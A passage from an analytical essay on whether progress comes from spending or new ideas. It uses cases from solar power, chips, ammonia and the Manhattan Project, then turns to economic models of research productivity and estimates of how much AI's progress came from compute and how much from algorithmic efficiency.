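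Sales helped pay for the research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, contributed about 60 percent of the fall in cost. This assumes that private companies produced half of the gains from research and that the policies caused all the private research, economies of scale and learning by doing. Even if private research had no effect, the policies would still account for roughly a third of the fall. In this industry, a growing market brought progress more by funding research than by giving manufacturers experience.

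Some of the progress in solar came from outside the industry. Chipmakers had already learned how to grow silicon crystals and slice them into wafers, and for years solar manufacturers used wafers that chipmakers had rejected. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such outside contributions account for at most about 23 percent of the progress. A solar company could not have obtained these gains just by increasing its own output, and a forecast based only on the solar industry's spending would have left out their source.

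The same improvements cannot continue forever. The yield had reached 95 percent by 2012, so a perfect yield could reduce the cost by only another 5 percent. Kavlak and colleagues recommend public research into other semiconductor materials in case silicon cannot be improved much further.

### Technologies that improved before anyone sold them

A learning curve usually begins when a product goes on sale. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* warns that costs do not generally follow the curve before then and may rise at first.

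Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 science-based technologies whose cost or performance improved rapidly without any commercial production, so experience in making the product for customers could not have caused the gains. Funk explains in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials made most of the rapid improvements possible by making better use of the physical effects on which each technology relied.

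This is strong evidence that an industry doesn't need mass production to make rapid progress. It is weaker evidence about how reliably research produces such gains, because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved quickly, which leaves out laboratories that spent the same money on materials that never worked.

Their findings also make the presence of a factory a less reliable way to distinguish industrial progress from basic research. A laboratory with a known target and a quick test can search among materials much as a manufacturer searches among production methods. But if no known material works well enough, the laboratory may need to understand the physics better before more testing is useful.

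### Chips: size, precision and cleverness

In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. Ten years later he attributed this growth to three sources: larger dies (the pieces of silicon that each hold one chip), finer features, and designs that wasted less space. He called the last of these "cleverness".

These gains multiply. A die with twice the area holds twice as many components. Halving the width of every feature fits four times as many in the same area, because each component shrinks in both directions. If a better layout also halves the space each component needs, the chip holds sixteen times as many components.

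Moore thought that designers had nearly run out of clever ways to fit more components on a chip, since the newest memory designs left almost no unused space. He expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years, with further growth coming from larger dies and finer features. If those two sources kept their earlier pace, his forecast implies that cleverness had supplied about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law is now usually stated as a two-year doubling.

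His forecast is an example of what may happen when one source of ideas runs low. He expected growth to slow but not stop, because the industry had other ways to improve the same product.

However, Moore's categories do not neatly separate ideas from investment, because "finer dimensions" covers many ideas as well as a great deal of expensive equipment. Before anyone could make finer features, physicists had to invent the transistor, in 1947. Engineers then had to work out how to put several components on one piece of silicon and print their patterns with light. Later reductions in size needed new light sources, chemicals and transistor designs, along with a growing number of researchers.

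The industry's spending is a poor guide to the importance of those ideas. Chipmakers have to buy new equipment for each generation of chips, but the integrated circuit only had to be invented once. Its invention therefore makes up a shrinking share of total spending, even though every chip still depends on it.

### Ammonia: a long search after a scientific advance

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia, the main ingredient of nitrogen fertiliser, from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. Chemists write the reaction as:

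N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that ammonia also breaks down into the two gases. The reaction eventually reaches a balance, and to make a useful amount of ammonia, chemists had to learn how to shift that balance. Nineteenth-century chemists worked out the theory. Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. At a given temperature, the balance satisfies:

*K* = *p*(NH₃)² / [*p*(N₂) × *p*(H₂)³]

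Each *p* is the pressure of one gas and *K* is a constant. If the total pressure doubles and the mixture stays the same, the top of the fraction grows fourfold and the bottom sixteenfold. If the share of ammonia is small, it must roughly double to restore the balance. Low temperatures also favour ammonia, but they make the reaction too slow. A practical process therefore needed high pressure and a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction without being used up.

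Fritz Haber demonstrated a process for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen on a laboratory bench in 1909. One of his catalysts was osmium, a metal too scarce for industrial use. To find a cheaper catalyst, Alwin Mittasch's team at the German chemical company BASF ran thousands of tests, using many small reactors to try different materials at the same time. They eventually settled on iron mixed with small amounts of oxides.

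This search had most of the features of industrial-scale progress. The team knew which reaction it wanted, could measure the ammonia from each trial, and could divide the work. With more test reactors, it could have run more trials in the same time. But the search made sense only because Haber and other chemists had already established the conditions under which ammonia could form. Thousands of tests at ordinary pressure would probably have produced very little.

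BASF also had to build the plant. Hot hydrogen under high pressure weakened the steel reactors until they burst. Carl Bosch, who led the work, solved this with an inner lining of soft iron and small holes in the outer steel that let leaking hydrogen escape. The company opened its first full-scale plant at Oppau in 1913, four years after Haber's demonstration.

BASF's spending on the catalyst search, the reactors and the compressors does not show how much each contributed to ammonia production, because the process needed all of them. Even the most expensive compressors would have produced almost no ammonia without a catalyst. Bosch's lining was also necessary, because without it the reactor could not contain the gas, however good the catalyst was. The elasticity of substitution between these parts was close to zero, so losing any one of them could have eliminated nearly all of the company's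 ammonia output.

### The Manhattan Project

Most of the money for the American atomic bomb programme went into factories, though the programme is famous for its physicists. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a total of about $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, in the prices of the time. A table in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* has the same figures for the main sites.

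Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took only 4 percent. A separate category for research and development took another 4 percent, so together they made up less than a tenth of the total.

Nearly three quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending was recorded as "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean mainly construction and large purchases. The United States was building a system that could keep producing weapons beyond the few bombs it made in 1945. Wellerstein thinks Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never reached industrial production, which he considers much more important than any gaps in the German physicists' understanding.

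Several ideas had to exist before this spending could achieve anything. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and soon realised that it could set off a chain reaction. They then had to estimate how much material a bomb would need, discover plutonium, and learn that it could be used instead of uranium. Wellerstein notes that physicists around the world knew the basic principles well before the United States used the bombs. The chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants were harder to reproduce.

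J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". The 4 percent share for Los Alamos is consistent with both claims.

The temptation to treat a share of cost as a share of importance has some basis in economics. Under standard assumptions, a producer that minimises its costs spends a share on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. Suppose that output is:

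*Y* = *F*^0.96 × *D*^0.04

Here *F* stands for factories and *D* for design work, and output is highest when design gets 4 percent of spending. Halving the design work reduces output by only 2.7 percent, but removing it reduces output to zero. The cost share describes the effect of a small change in spending on an input, not the effect of losing that input.

The plutonium bomb came close to this extreme case. The simplest design fired one piece of nuclear material into another, as in a gun. In 1944 Los Alamos found that this would not work with plutonium from reactors, which released so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would start too early and blow the material apart. The laboratory had to develop implosion instead, using explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Hanford, which made the plutonium, cost about five times as much as Los Alamos, but its output would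 have been useless in the war without a working implosion design.

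## Can money buy new ideas?

Industries use new ideas all the time. Research accounted for more than half of the fall in the cost of solar modules, and the "finer dimensions" in Moore's 1975 breakdown of chip progress depended on a long series of inventions. Industry therefore must differ from basic research in how reliably extra spending produces useful ideas.

### The Jones model

Economists often describe the supply of ideas with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and write it as:

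*Ȧ* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the level of knowledge, measured by how good the technology is, for example by the number of transistors on a chip. *Ȧ* ("A dot") is how much *A* rises each year. *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.

The exponent *λ* is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the new knowledge produced in a year. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number adds only 41 percent, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

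The exponent *β* describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the yearly growth rate:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is zero, growth depends only on effort, and a team of fixed size can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If *β* is above zero, each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder. For example, if *λ* and *β* are both 1, a technology that is twice as good as before needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate. If *β* is below zero, existing knowledge helps so much that growth accelerates even with a fixed team. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that *β* is above zero in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

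Growth stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate. If *g*(*L*) and *g*(*A*) are the growth rates of effort and knowledge, then *λg*(*L*) must equal *βg*(*A*), so:

*g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*(*L*)

When *β* is above zero, steady progress therefore requires steadily growing effort. Progress continues if the team stays the same size, because *A*^*β* rises by the same amount every year. But the percentage gain shrinks each year, much as it does in a factory that always runs the same number of trials.

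### How much more research progress now takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in several industries. They usually calculated research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. They called the result the effective number of researchers, although some of the spending went to equipment.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes progress in chips to be a stable 35 percent a year, which doubles the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The research effort needed to maintain that rate rose more than 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, or about 7 percent a year, so it doubled roughly every ten years. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, and each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. In the Jones model, these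 figures make *β* about 0.19 times *λ*.

If *λ* is 1 and chipmakers had stopped increasing their research effort in 2014, the industry would slow down a great deal, but only over decades. By a rough calculation, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about 3.3 years after a decade and 6 years after three decades.

Bloom and colleagues compared research on corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the growth in those crops' yields. Yields kept rising, but research effort grew much faster, and research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year.

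For medicine, they measured progress by the years of life gained as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease. They found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure of research. Here they counted publications and clinical trials instead of money, so the result is weaker evidence of what extra spending would buy.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that these results depend on what counts as one idea. If an idea is defined as a fixed percentage increase in the number of transistors, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. If it is defined as a fixed number of added transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

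Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips and crops as percentage growth, but progress in medicine as extra years of life. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.9 if progress is measured in percentage terms, and that it rose slightly if each additional year of life takes more ideas than the last.

This makes it hard to compare one field with another, and it weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find in every field. Bloom and colleagues wrote that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. But a forecaster does not need to define an idea to estimate when chip density will next double. Under any definition, the doubling took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

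Guzey and colleagues also argue that progress can become harder within every existing field without becoming harder overall, because new fields replace old ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. To address this possibility, Bloom and colleagues also studied the American economy as a whole, and found that it must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. They measured innovation by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. Guzey and colleagues consider this a terrible measure, partly for reasons unrelated to chips or crops.

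### What steady spending can and cannot show

The chip industry was always limited by ideas, since it could not have kept shrinking transistors without new ones, but more spending seems to have produced more of them. The cost of new ideas also rose at a fairly steady rate, so companies could plan for it. If wages grow by 3 percent a year and research effort has to grow by 7 percent, the research budget must grow by about 10 percent.

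Moore's law is a favourable example, however. Economists study it because it lasted so long. An industry that increased its research spending just as quickly but found nothing useful would probably have lost its funding, and few people would now collect data on it.

The data also cannot show what happens when spending jumps. Chip research and chip density both grew at steady rates, so we can estimate only the ratio of *β* to *λ*. The same history fits a *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 0.19, or a *λ* of 0.25 with a *β* of about 0.05. Suddenly doubling the research effort would temporarily double the rate of progress in the first case, but raise it by only 19 percent in the second.

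This is a serious gap for anyone who applies the history of chips to AI. AI companies have increased their spending far faster than 7 percent a year, so their progress depends much more on *λ* by itself. They cannot work out its value from forty years of steady growth in the chip industry.

### Why research became more expensive

Research productivity may be falling because researchers find the easiest ideas first. In that case *β* reflects something permanent about the technology, and spending can only compensate for it. But some of the fall may have come from the way research expanded.

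*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled over the same period. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the new recruits would have been less productive on average. A field with ten times as many researchers, each half as productive on average, has only five times the effective effort.

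Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. They found that people who left research had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, while people who moved into research had been earning more than the graduates who remained in other work. This suggests that people on the borderline between research and other work were less able than the average researcher. Most of the estimated decline in researchers' average ability came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates choosing research fell, which raised average ability slightly.

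Earnings are an imperfect measure of ability, especially in jobs that people take partly out of interest. Ekerdt and Wu's model allows for such preferences, but its estimate still depends heavily on assumptions about how ability is distributed. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes a range of 37 to 53 percent from another version of the paper. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found more direct evidence in Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially as universities expanded their programmes after 2002.

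This decline should end once the share of people in research stops rising. Earlier estimates treated the whole fall in research productivity as permanent, so they set *β* too high. Correcting for this raises Ekerdt and Wu's forecast of long-run growth in income per person by a factor of 1.85, or half a percentage point a year in a simple version of the model. Money buys more ideas in the long run than the past record suggests, but rapid expansion can still waste some of it.

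Another possible cause is the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it, so researchers need to train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in teams to combine what they know. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026) report that teams now produce 80 percent of American patents, up from 45 percent in 1976. The burden of knowledge may explain part of this change. Kim and colleagues' model starts from the fact that teams have become more productive relative to lone inventors, which could also have other causes.

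Extra money can also raise the pay of existing researchers without producing much more research. Training a scientist takes years, so when governments suddenly spend more, laboratories compete for the same people. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that a significant part of the increase in US government research spending had gone into higher salaries.

Noahpinion argues that AI will remove this limit, because a company can run more AI researchers by building more computers. These AI researchers also wouldn't need decades of training to reach the frontier of a field. If that happens, the supply of researchers will respond to money much more quickly, though progress may not respond as quickly.

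### Why twice as many researchers may not bring twice the progress

Trammell thinks that the Jones model and similar models overstate how much extra researchers can speed up progress. In these models, a *λ* below 1 reduces the benefit of each doubling of research effort, but another doubling always helps. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times faster, and a million times as many make it a thousand times faster. The models therefore imply that enough researchers could improve a technology by any amount in an afternoon.

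He proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that people use to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. If *P* is the amount of effort that today's methods can absorb, his proposal amounts to replacing *L* in the Jones model with whichever is smaller, *L* or *P*:

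*Ȧ* = min(*L*, *P*)^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Above the ceiling, extra researchers add nothing until someone finds a way to raise it. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project, as an example of a technology that raises the ceiling.

Part of the difficulty is getting researchers to try different things. Trammell points out that copies of the same AI model have very similar biases. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to give AI systems more varied ways of thinking than a human team has, but he considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today.

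Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than this ceiling. If so, it does not undermine the history of chips, where research effort grew by a few percent a year and companies had time to reorganise. It would matter if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and their number grew extremely quickly. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast the ceiling rises | Effect of automating research |
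|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
| Faster than the technology itself, but slower than research effort | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

Nobody has good data on which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a set period. This would show when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, provided researchers could separate that effect from the problem becoming harder as the easy improvements run out.

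In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the 1995 model, divides research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. He asks how a laboratory with a fixed budget should split its money between people and machines.

Suppose people do all the tasks in a project, every task costs the same, and the project needs them in fixed proportions. If a machine takes over half the tasks at almost no cost, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, so progress doubles. Making the machine even better at those tasks adds almost nothing, because the remaining tasks already take nearly all the money.

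In this model, a larger budget is more useful than a better machine, because the laboratory can spend the extra money wherever research is held up. At any given moment, doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress. But this assumes that wages and equipment prices stay the same and that the laboratory can divide its work without limit. Ekerdt and Wu's evidence casts doubt on whether a rapidly growing field can keep hiring people of the same quality at the same wage, and Trammell challenges the assumption about dividing the work.

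### Does basic research respond to money too?

In the 1960s, two American government bodies paid for studies of where useful technologies had come from. The studies reached opposite conclusions, which shows how hard it is to measure the value of basic research.

The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced the origins of about 20 weapons systems to roughly 700 important research results. Its investigators classified 91 percent of these results as technology and 9 percent as science. Nearly all the science had been aimed at a practical need, and only 0.3 percent of the results came from undirected research.

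The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then commissioned a study called TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968). It examined five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. About 70 percent of the key events it identified came from research with no practical mission.

The two groups chose different technologies, and each study produced an answer that suited its sponsor, but they differed most in how far back they looked. Project Hindsight mostly covered the 20 years after the Second World War. TRACES went back much further and found that undirected research had been most active 20 to 30 years before an innovation, so a study that stops at 20 years will miss most of that work.

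The findings therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Engineers can make a great deal of progress over ten or twenty years with science that already exists, but over fifty years they probably need new science. This supports using spending trends for short-term forecasts of an industry, but is a reason to be more careful with long-term ones.

Neither study shows how funding affects basic research. Counting events gives a minor measurement the same weight as the discovery that everything else depends on. Shares of spending can similarly hide the importance of a small laboratory. Even if most innovations depend on undirected research, doubling its funding might not have produced the crucial discoveries any sooner.

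*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) measures the output of science more directly. It uses citations to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to measure whether later researchers treated a paper as a replacement for earlier work or as an addition to it. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the original but none of the works the original cites, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the older works. The average is the original paper's disruption score.

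For example, if six later papers cite only the original, two cite both, and two cite only the older works, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Park and colleagues found that average scores for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science.

Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that errors in the data caused most of this decline. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite both that paper and its sources, so the paper gets the highest possible score of 1 if it is cited at all. Missing references are more common for older papers, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. Park and colleagues replied that scores still fall after they adjust for papers without references. Even so, the dispute makes the size of the original decline hard to trust.

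Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. If this is right, basic research looks more like a field with a very low *λ* or a high *β* than one that has run out of discoveries. But the score depends on citation habits as well as the importance of results. A useful discovery can get a low score because careful authors who cite it also cite the work it builds on.

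Bhattacharya and Packalen blame incentives for the slowdown in science. When universities and funding agencies judge scientists by how often others cite them, scientists have less reason to explore new ideas, which are riskier and take longer to attract attention. Bhattacharya and Packalen show that a paper's novelty is related to its scientific impact but distinct from it, and suggest rewarding novelty as well as citations. If they are right, extra money for basic research may mostly pay for safe additions to existing work, and changing how agencies choose projects could achieve more than a larger budget.

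A chipmaker that rewards the wrong work for long loses sales, but funders of basic research have no such check and must rely on other scientists' opinions. Money probably buys more basic research and some discoveries, but nobody has measured a stable relation between spending and discoveries like the one for chips.

Another way to study the supply of ideas is to look at how soon an invention appears after it becomes possible. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, which suggests that the necessary parts and knowledge were available to many people. By contrast, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 sped up weaving with little more than wood and cord, which weavers had owned for thousands of years.

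In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry and construction, studied how long inventions took to appear once their ingredients existed. An AI model made the estimates, so they are judgments, not dates from a historical record. It is also easy to see an invention as obvious in hindsight and to overlook a tool or material that earlier inventors lacked.

Even an accurate estimate of a long delay would leave its cause uncertain. Perhaps nobody had thought of the invention, or demand was too low to justify developing it. More money could have helped if inventors already had a goal and needed time to experiment, but much less if nobody had recognised the problem.

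## How much of AI's progress came from scale and how much from ideas?

AI models have improved because developers trained them with far more compute and because training methods got better. To judge whether AI now progresses like an industry, we need to know how much each contributed, and whether better methods would have achieved as much without the extra compute. Researchers can estimate how much compute went into a model, but they can't directly observe the quality of its methods, so they usually infer algorithmic efficiency from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain.

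### The usual accounting

Cunningham and colleagues write the standard model as:

*C* = *A* × *T*

Here *T* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *C* is an index of capability that would rise in proportion to compute if methods never changed. Suppose a new model trained with 100 units of compute performs as well as a model built with old methods and 1,000 units. Then *C* is 1,000, *T* is 100 and *A* is 10. Economists calculate total factor productivity in the same way.

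A remainder of this kind includes clever algorithms, but also better training text and any error in the compute estimates, so a large remainder doesn't prove that researchers had many good ideas.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024 by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate, based on hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving roughly every eight months. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold. The paper concludes that efficiency improved faster than in other kinds of software but mattered less than the growth in compute.

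The 22,000-fold gain in efficiency accounts for about 38 percent of the growth in effective compute, and the ten-million-fold increase in training compute accounts for about 62 percent. Because the two factors multiply, each share is that factor's part of the sum of their base-10 logarithms, which are 4.3 for efficiency and 7 for training compute.

### Why the estimates differ so much

A simple way to estimate efficiency gains is to choose a level of performance and plot the compute that successive models needed to reach it. Few models have both a known compute budget and a comparable test score, so each trend line is fitted to only a handful of points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), also by Ho, mentions one trend line that implied a 30,000-fold gain per year.

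Other researchers fit one statistical model to all the data at once, which uses more of it but requires stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, but some have better algorithms and data than others, and their compute budgets differ too. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, showed that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

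Measuring capability over a long period is also difficult, because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They modelled each score as:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

In this formula, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent. Many models took several of the same tests, so the formula can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single test suits both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

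Ho and colleagues found faster efficiency growth than earlier studies did, but their results are broadly consistent with those studies. Their method reduces the problem of outdated tests, but it treats capability as a single number, even though some companies' models are much better at coding than at interpreting images.

Several later estimates fall near the original one. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.5-fold for the whole of training. Others are much lower or higher, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic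 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at the models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any before them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | About 1.6-fold |
| Ho | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later phases | About 10-fold, probably between 2 and 50 |
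| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Catching up can take much less compute than leading. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. According to Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT for about 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so savings of this kind are little evidence of how fast the leading companies can advance.

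The highest estimates are also hard to reconcile with the changes researchers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold in that time. As Ho points out, the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### What the small improvements add up to

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual methods by training models themselves. They started with a small Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all leading language models now use. In a series of ablation experiments, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, adjusted the settings, and measured how much extra compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

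Most of the gains were modest. A newer way of representing word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, a simple calculation that the network repeats many times, saved a factor of 1.17. Changing where the network rescales its internal values saved a factor of 1.87. The modern procedure for adjusting the model's numbers saved a factor of 1.67 compared with an older one. Changing how quickly those adjustments shrink during training made less than a 5 percent difference.

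The gains also didn't multiply as expected. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the most common type of language model before 2017, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. If the separate gains multiplied, the Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but they measured 7.9 times less.

They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested the engine this way would overestimate how much engines had improved. Similarly, an older component may perform badly in a modern network partly because researchers designed the rest of the network around its replacement.

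The size of this effect is uncertain. The separate gains from four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 predict a combined gain of a factor of 3.55. The measured factor is only 1.33 when calculated from curves fitted to many runs, but 2.7, most of the predicted gain, when calculated from individual runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for changes that were hard to test on small models. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. The total is:

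7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger. If these experiments are roughly right, AI did not become thousands of times more efficient by accumulating small refinements like those that made solar modules cheaper.

### Two ideas whose value grew with compute

Scale-dependent innovations, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, could explain the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The part of the error that training can remove fell as follows:

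- LSTM: error ∝ *T*^(−0.067)
- early-style Transformer: error ∝ *T*^(−0.089)

The small difference between the exponents matters a great deal over many orders of magnitude. When a developer trains the Transformer with ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times as much, to match the improvement, so the Transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles.

In the experiments, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was a factor of about 6 at 10^15 calculations. By 10^22 calculations, that factor would grow about 200-fold, so an LSTM would need about 1,200 times as much compute as the Transformer. The components researchers added to the Transformer after 2017 barely changed its scaling exponent, so they save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

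The other scale-dependent innovation was a better way of dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes a model 5.4 times larger but gives it only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both equally, by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in compute. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, so Gundlach and colleagues call the change Chinchilla rebalancing. The old rule wasted little compute on the small models Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but it wasted more as models grew.

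Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The combined gain over an LSTM comes to 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
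| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The factor of 352 is lower than 1,200 because it applies to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule. The shares are again calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. Although 352 is only about a tenth of the total gain of 3,360, the total would be less than 10 without it. Adding the logarithms for the two scale-dependent innovations and dividing by the total gives (2.55 + 0.57)/3.53, or 88 percent.

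The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text, many untested improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap. Even if small improvements explained all of it, the two scale-dependent ideas would make up 72 percent of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

So a few ideas mattered far more than the rest, which counts against the view that AI advances mainly through routine refinement. But the same ideas would have achieved much less if compute had stayed scarce. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 calculations, all the algorithmic progress since the LSTM could amount to only about a 20-fold gain in efficiency.

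This also suggests how a few large ideas could produce smooth progress. Christiano's case for smoothness requires that no small group of improvements matters far more than the others. The Transformer seems to violate that condition, but its advantage grew gradually because companies increased training compute about fourfold a year and gained a little more from the design with each increase.

Measured efficiency can therefore grow without a new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more and more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Nobody invents anything new during the series, so the 63 percent growth comes entirely from the added compute.

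Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this means for forecasts:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose that algorithms are at level 1,000 and compute is at 100. Capability is then 100 × 100, or 10,000. Doubling compute would quadruple capability, but doubling the quality of the algorithms would not change it, because there is too little compute to use them. If AI works this way, a forecast that efficiency will keep tripling every year after compute stops growing would be badly wrong.

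But AI progress may depend less on compute than its history suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large-scale training because they expected compute to grow. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how well that search would go, because the leading companies have not had to rely on it.

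### How far the experiments can be trusted

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to Transformers with at most 29 million parameters and LSTMs with at most 20.5 million. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations. The figures for 2023 therefore assume that the fitted curves continue for another five orders of magnitude.

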